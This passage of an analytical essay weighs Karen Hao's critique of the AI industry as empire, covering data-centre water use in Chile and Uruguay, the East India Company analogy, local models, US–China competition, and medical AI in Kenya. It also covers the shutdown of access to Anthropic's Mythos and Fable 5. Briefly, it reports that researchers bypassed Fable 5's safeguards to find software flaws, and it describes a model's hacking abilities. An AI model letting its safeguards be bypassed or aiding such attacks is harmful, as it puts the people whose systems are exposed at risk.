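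By Hao's account, OpenAI defended the work as necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity, and she wondered whom the company counted as human. Okinyi was glad that people around the world used ChatGPT, but he said that making it safe had destroyed his family.

### The water in Cerrillos

In 2019 Google sought permission for a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Members of a local water group, MOSACAT, went through the 347-page filing and found that the centre could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second during a historic drought. They fought for years to be heard before Google's headquarters sent people to meet them, and those people spoke only English.

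As first published, *Empire of AI* put the centre's possible water use at more than a thousand times that of the population. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025), who writes a blog about AI and the environment, pointed out that this could not be right. He calculated that it implied each resident used about a fifth of a litre a day, less than a person needs to drink. He suspected that someone had mistaken cubic metres for litres, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

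Hao replied that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the water utility about the units but got no answer, so they relied on local journalists and organisations who backed the figures. After a second inquiry, Hao (2025) confirmed in December that the utility's document had used the wrong unit, and took full responsibility for the error.

| | Data centre, litres a year | Cerrillos residents, litres a year | Ratio |
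|---|---|---|---|
| *Empire of AI*, original figures | 5.33 billion | 5.10 million | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion | 5.10 billion | 1.045 |
| Masley's estimate of likely use, recalculated | 1.39 billion | 5.10 billion | 0.27 |

The corrected ratio still uses the maximum Google could draw. Masley expects actual use to be much lower, because Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, used only about a fifth of a similar allowance. He assumes 3.8 million litres a day, but he also makes an error, converting this to 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.39 billion. The correct figure is about 2.6% of what the wider water system supplies to some 650,000 people.

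Hao kept the maximum because experts disagree on what discount to apply, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48% more water for three existing data centres in Spain. Hao's new sentence, that the centre "could use" more water than all the residents, is accurate but describes a maximum.

She also corrected the book's global estimate that AI would consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That range is the projection for water withdrawn, most of which power stations return to its source. The same study puts consumption at about a tenth as much.

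The residents' case still holds after the correction. A request for more water than all of a municipality's households use is large, especially in a drought, and Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told Undark (2025) that AI data centres will be a big problem in places already short of water. A court ordered Google to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, and the company halted the project in 2024. The residents had to struggle for a hearing, but they had a court that could rule against one of the world's richest companies, which colonial subjects could seldom count on.

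Masley also objected more broadly to the chapter, which describes torture and plunder under colonial rule and then presents data centres as a continuation of them. He thinks a country that hosts a data centre may simply be trading a little water for industry it can tax. Hao replied that most of their differences were philosophical and that her book was open about its standpoint. Masley later praised her for the corrections, though he still disagreed with parts of her presentation.

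Masley is right about the scale, but a fair trade requires both sides to know the terms. When Google planned a data centre in Uruguay, the environment ministry kept the water figures confidential until a researcher, Daniel Pena, sued and won in 2023. The plan was for two million gallons of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use. Later that year Google switched to a waterless cooling system and cut the project to a third of its size. Masley estimates that the original centre would actually have used about 0.3% of the local supply. He may be right, but no one in Montevideo could have checked while the ministry kept the figures confidential.

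### The East India Company comparison

Hao first applied the word "empire" to the AI industry as a whole. In the book, each company is its own empire, competing with the others. In May 2025 she told Hendrix that the United States is an empire too, and that the companies and the government are trying to use each other. The companies gain access to the highest levels of power and build data centres abroad that are hard to undo, while the government gains what she calls missionaries for American expansion.

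Hao's model for the empires of AI is the East India Company. In her account, the company began with mutually beneficial trade, turned its economic leverage into political leverage, and eventually did as it liked with the Crown's backing, until the state took over what it had built.

Hao says the East India Company ruled India for a couple of hundred years, roughly double the real figure. The company was founded in 1600 but governed large territories only from the mid-eighteenth century until 1858. The correction arguably helps her case, because the company was mainly a trader for its first century and a half, and few people in 1700 could have guessed that it would rule India.

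But the East India Company became a ruler by means that no AI company has. It had an army, and in 1765 a weakened Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It also held a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia, whereas OpenAI has American and Chinese competitors that an unhappy government could switch to, with some difficulty. The analogy is useful for showing how commercial dependence can lead to political influence, which a company can gain to some extent without soldiers.

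The alliance between company and state was also less secure than Hao suggests. Parliament spent decades tightening its control over the East India Company before the Crown replaced the company as India's ruler in 1858, and Washington could do the same to OpenAI. That might reassure Americans who worry about corporate power, but Indians were still under foreign rule after the Crown took over.

### Small models and local elites

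Hao told the AI Now Institute that countries other than the United States and China should start from their own problems and build small, specialised models, controlled by the communities concerned. She does not want poorer countries to build their own versions of OpenAI. Besides Te Hiku, she cites Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. In August 2026, she told Mahale that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local" (*Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*).

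Te Hiku shows that this can work, which contradicts Hao's remark to Hendrix that the world has no example of technology developed in a more democratic spirit. But Te Hiku had help and luck. It adapted a model from Mozilla, which is American, and New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for the transcription project, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Māori's alphabet and sounds are close enough to those of English for existing tools to work, and Jason Edward Lewis of the Indigenous AI Network says most other indigenous communities are too small for such "happy accidents". Community control is also slow. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes how fair data licences take time and trust to set up, which limits how far such projects can grow.

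Even Jones and Mahelona expect to need the big companies if they want Māori voice assistants on ordinary phones. Some Māori institutions have already compromised. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) reports that the office of the Māori Trustee agreed with Microsoft in 2024 that Māori data would stay in the company's New Zealand data centres under Māori rules.

A speech recogniser also cannot advise a nurse or write software. A country that relied only on small models might keep control of its data but miss most of what AGI could offer. Hao's alternative is therefore more convincing as an addition to large models than as a replacement for them.

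Another question is who decides on a community's behalf. For *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini generate 1,536 images of people whose names suggested high, low or uncertain caste. In some images of joint worship, a high-caste person led the prayer while a low-caste person sat to one side. Singh and colleagues trace such images to a belief in upper-caste superiority that long predates British rule. They warn that decolonial approaches can make this hierarchy newly respectable by presenting it as authentic Indian tradition, and say that upper-caste groups in India increasingly use them this way.

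The warning also applies to Hao's proposal, though they were not writing about her. A caste that dominates a village could also control the village's model, and Dalits, the groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, might gain nothing from Silicon Valley's absence. An American model would not protect them either, since the images came from Gemini. Te Hiku's rule that contributors own their recordings offers some protection, because contributors can withhold them from their own leaders as well as from Google.

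## Would a US AGI win benefit everyone?

Te Hiku's contributors can withhold their recordings, but they have no say in whether an American company builds AGI. Whether they would benefit from it depends partly on what counts as a benefit.

### Four readings of the claim

"A US AGI win would benefit everyone" can mean that everyone would be better off than today, or that everyone would be better off than if China had won. It can also mean that everyone would get a fair share of what AGI produces, or that every people would keep self-rule, the power to run their country through institutions they control. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

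An American win could make another country richer and still leave it further behind the United States. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has an income of 100 and the other country has 10. After an American win, they have 400 and 15. If China had won, the other country would have had 13.

| Reading | Other country's position in the invented example | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
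| Better off than today | 15 against 10, a gain of 50% | Yes |
| Better off than under a Chinese win | 15 against 13 | Yes |
| A fair share | 3.6% of the two countries' joint income, down from 9.1% | Disputable |
| Self-rule | Income does not measure it | Unknown |

A 50% gain would change many lives, but this country gets only 5 of the two countries' 305 units of new income, or 1.6%. Whether that is unfair depends on where the new income came from. The country is 50% richer and has little to complain about if Americans produced all of the new income unaided, but it has a claim to more if the models learned from its people's writing and its workers labelled the data for $2 an hour. By inference, the work of Couldry and Mejias supports a demand for a larger share.

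A falling share also makes it harder for a country to keep its doctors and buy computer chips. In the example, Americans' income goes from ten times the other country's to almost 27 times, so they can more easily outbid it for both.

These are national totals, but "everyone" means individual people. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American model may be worse off even if the Philippines as a whole gains. Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly false, as it would be for railways or free trade. Its defenders can make the weaker but still large claim that nearly every country would gain, and most people in each.

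Self-rule needs a different example. Suppose an American company gives every country a free medical AI that is better than any doctor. Child deaths fall by half. Ten years later, most countries train few doctors because hardly anyone wants to see one. The company can switch the system off in any country at any time, but has never done so or threatened to.

People are healthier than before and pay nothing for it. Yet a minister who wants to tax American technology companies will now hesitate, even though nobody has asked him to. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, call this domination, meaning that one party can interfere in another's affairs at will. They consider that power wrong even if its holder is kind.

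Countries already depend on technology that the United States controls. The American military runs GPS, which the whole world uses for free, and it could deny the signal to a region. Few drivers feel dominated by this, but the European Union and China disliked the dependence enough to spend billions on their own satellites, which a poor country can't afford. A country that lost GPS would also still have people who can read a map, but a country that relied on AI in place of surgeons and then lost access would need more than a decade to train new ones.

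### Is the choice between America and China?

Amodei argues for American leadership on the assumption that China will probably lead if the United States does not. Hao thinks Silicon Valley makes this argument because it is profitable. She told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that companies ask for unfettered access to resources and warn that otherwise China will win and human rights will disappear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, placed in The Washington Post the day after he attended Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI, which had cut its Venezuelan workers' bonuses, sold data labelling and could expect to sell more of it in such a war.

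Hao mainly argues that the industry's promises did not come true. Companies said American technology would dominate the world if Washington left them unregulated and restricted exports to China. She told Giussani in the Green European Journal that TikTok instead became the most popular social media platform and Chinese open models spread, even in the United States.

She is right that the companies promised too much, but a rival that keeps catching up makes the race more real. The American and Chinese governments now act on it, even if it began as a sales pitch. By late 2026 American companies had the strongest models, and the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, said American limits on chip sales were helping to extend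 the American lead.

Hao also doubts that the AGI race has a finishing line. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she argues that AGI is an "unmoored" concept because scientists do not agree on what intelligence is. Elsewhere she describes the movements behind it as quasi-religious. The definition is loose, but in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, one of them 27 years old. The launch involved some showmanship. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the security researcher Stanislav Fort got eight much smaller models to detect another of the flaws. Still, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos could carry out attacks that would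 take human professionals days.

One model's skill at hacking doesn't prove that AGI is close, but it makes the goal of building AGI hard to dismiss as a myth. A model that can break into banks' computer systems also affects the balance of power between countries, whether or not people call it intelligent.

Hao's objection is stronger against the idea that every other country must choose a winner. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI* that the country's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has refused to align with either side. African developers do much the same. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer switched to Google's open-weight Gemma, whose smaller versions need less computing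 power and fit on a phone. Munga concludes that developers who use Chinese models are "choosing what China offers" and would take a better American product if one existed.

These developers benefit when two suppliers compete for their business. A lasting US AGI win would weaken that competition, so the best outcome for Uganda may be that nobody wins. Amodei would reply that a stable draw may be impossible if each generation of AI helps to build the next. That forecast may be right, but it is uncertain. A pause is another possible alternative. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself repeated calls in June for a global pause, which the Trump administration finds unacceptable.

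### Is American leadership better for other countries?

Hao says the industry also broke its promise that its dominance would make the world more liberal. She calls its effect "deeply illiberalising" and says its platforms and AI have helped to erode democratic institutions.

Technology's share of the blame for the damage is hard to determine, since democracies have also declined for reasons such as inflation, war and corruption. But even if Hao is entirely right, her charge would show that American leadership has been worse than advertised, and Amodei's argument requires only that it be better than Chinese leadership. The Chinese government censors the internet, imprisons dissidents and has put the Uyghurs of Xinjiang under mass surveillance. Hao does not discuss this record in the interview with Giussani. She says people should stop treating AI as a race between good and bad guys, and hopes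 Europe will offer a third way.

Other critics don't compare an American win with a Chinese one either, so they give little help in judging which a Kenyan should prefer. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) list Baidu beside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that set standards for everyone else, but they don't ask which country's companies would be better to depend on. Couldry and Mejias include China in their theory but don't rank it against the US.

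In their comparison, proponents infer how a government would treat foreigners from how it treats its own citizens, but colonial history gives little support for that inference. Britain, for example, had a parliament, a lively press and independent courts while it ruled India.

A 2026 dispute shows the value and limits of the protection American institutions offer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and in March a federal court blocked the move as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." A Chinese court seems unlikely to do this for Alibaba. However, the surveillance Anthropic refused to support was domestic, and the court protected the right of an American company, so neither the refusal nor the ruling does much to protect someone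 in Nairobi whom an American agency wants to watch.

Chinese companies currently offer other countries more control over the technology itself. Most leading American models run on their makers' servers, while a developer in Kampala who has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. According to figures Munga cites, developers have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. These are counts of adapted models, not users. A Chinese company that reached AGI might also keep it closed. For now, though, someone who cares most about free speech and someone who cares most about self-rule could reasonably prefer different countries' AI.

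### Do the benefits reach poorer countries?

The World Bank (2026) thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Those are large gaps. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

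But a patient can benefit without being online if the clinic has a connection. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Njeri, a clinical officer there, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She told Michigan Public (2026) that the child "would have just gone home" without the tool's help.

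Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Seven of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

A later randomised trial also measured whether patients recovered. It covered more than 9,600 patients in 16 clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. Those with the tool made better decisions and kept better notes. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their visits and 2.0% of the other group's, ReachMD reports, a difference that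 could easily be due to chance.

If the groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 106 failures against 96. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. It also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better. The result doesn't show that medical AI is useless in Kenya, but a fall in clinicians' errors doesn't prove that patients are healthier.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria in 2024, six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot raised pupils' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but some of it may have come from the added teaching time, since the comparison group got no extra lessons. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and found no average gain from an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners who had been doing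 well did better with the advice, while those who had been struggling did worse.

AI Consult fits Birhane's qualified position fairly well, because Penda, a Kenyan health company, adapted an American model to its own clinics. This is also an inference, since her 2020 paper predates such tools. Penda chose the tool and could stop using it, but Penda does not control the underlying model.

### Can someone take them away?

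Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release widely. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The 11 partners it named were all American, and Britain was the only other country with access. The European Commission met the company at least three times without getting the model. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment firms, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, had asked to test their own systems with it. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected that a company could restrict access by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable."

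In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named 14 of the new countries. All except India were rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America. The list was incomplete, so organisations in those regions may have had access.

Anthropic had a serious reason for caution, because a tool that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Excluded countries also benefited indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and many of the new partners maintain software that organisations and governments around the world rely on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, Kenyan banks can use the fix too. But the fixes would not cover software that a Kenyan bank had written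 for itself, and attackers might get similar models before the bank did. Indonesian commentator Tuhu Nugraha argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) that the countries with the least warning may also have the weakest defences. A short list of partners was not the only option, since OpenAI had offered a somewhat less capable security model to thousands of vetted defenders in April.

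Later in June, the thought experiment about medical AI came partly true. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for approved partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it disagreed with the order but was complying. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its customers, but it could not protect their access because the US government could also order it cut off.

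The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same flaws. So the government had cut foreigners off from an American model because of an ability they could also get from a Chinese model.

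*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a British member of parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. No hospital can have depended much on Fable 5 after three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners were still waiting. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

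Those who lost access included close American allies, who would presumably belong to the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes, so membership evidently wouldn't guarantee supply. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that such unilateral control might increase American leverage at first but later encourage allies to depend less on American AI. Britain's privileged position did not last either. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the AI Security Institute had not been given the next version to test before its release, although similar American organisations had.

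The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises countries to gain from AI without "deepening dependence on any single supplier." Open-weight models are the obvious way to do that, since nobody else can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. But nobody can take a copy back from a criminal either, which is a good reason not to publish the weights of a model like Mythos. As models become more capable, the safety case for keeping them on their makers' servers gets stronger, and countries that rely on them stand to lose more if someone turns them off.
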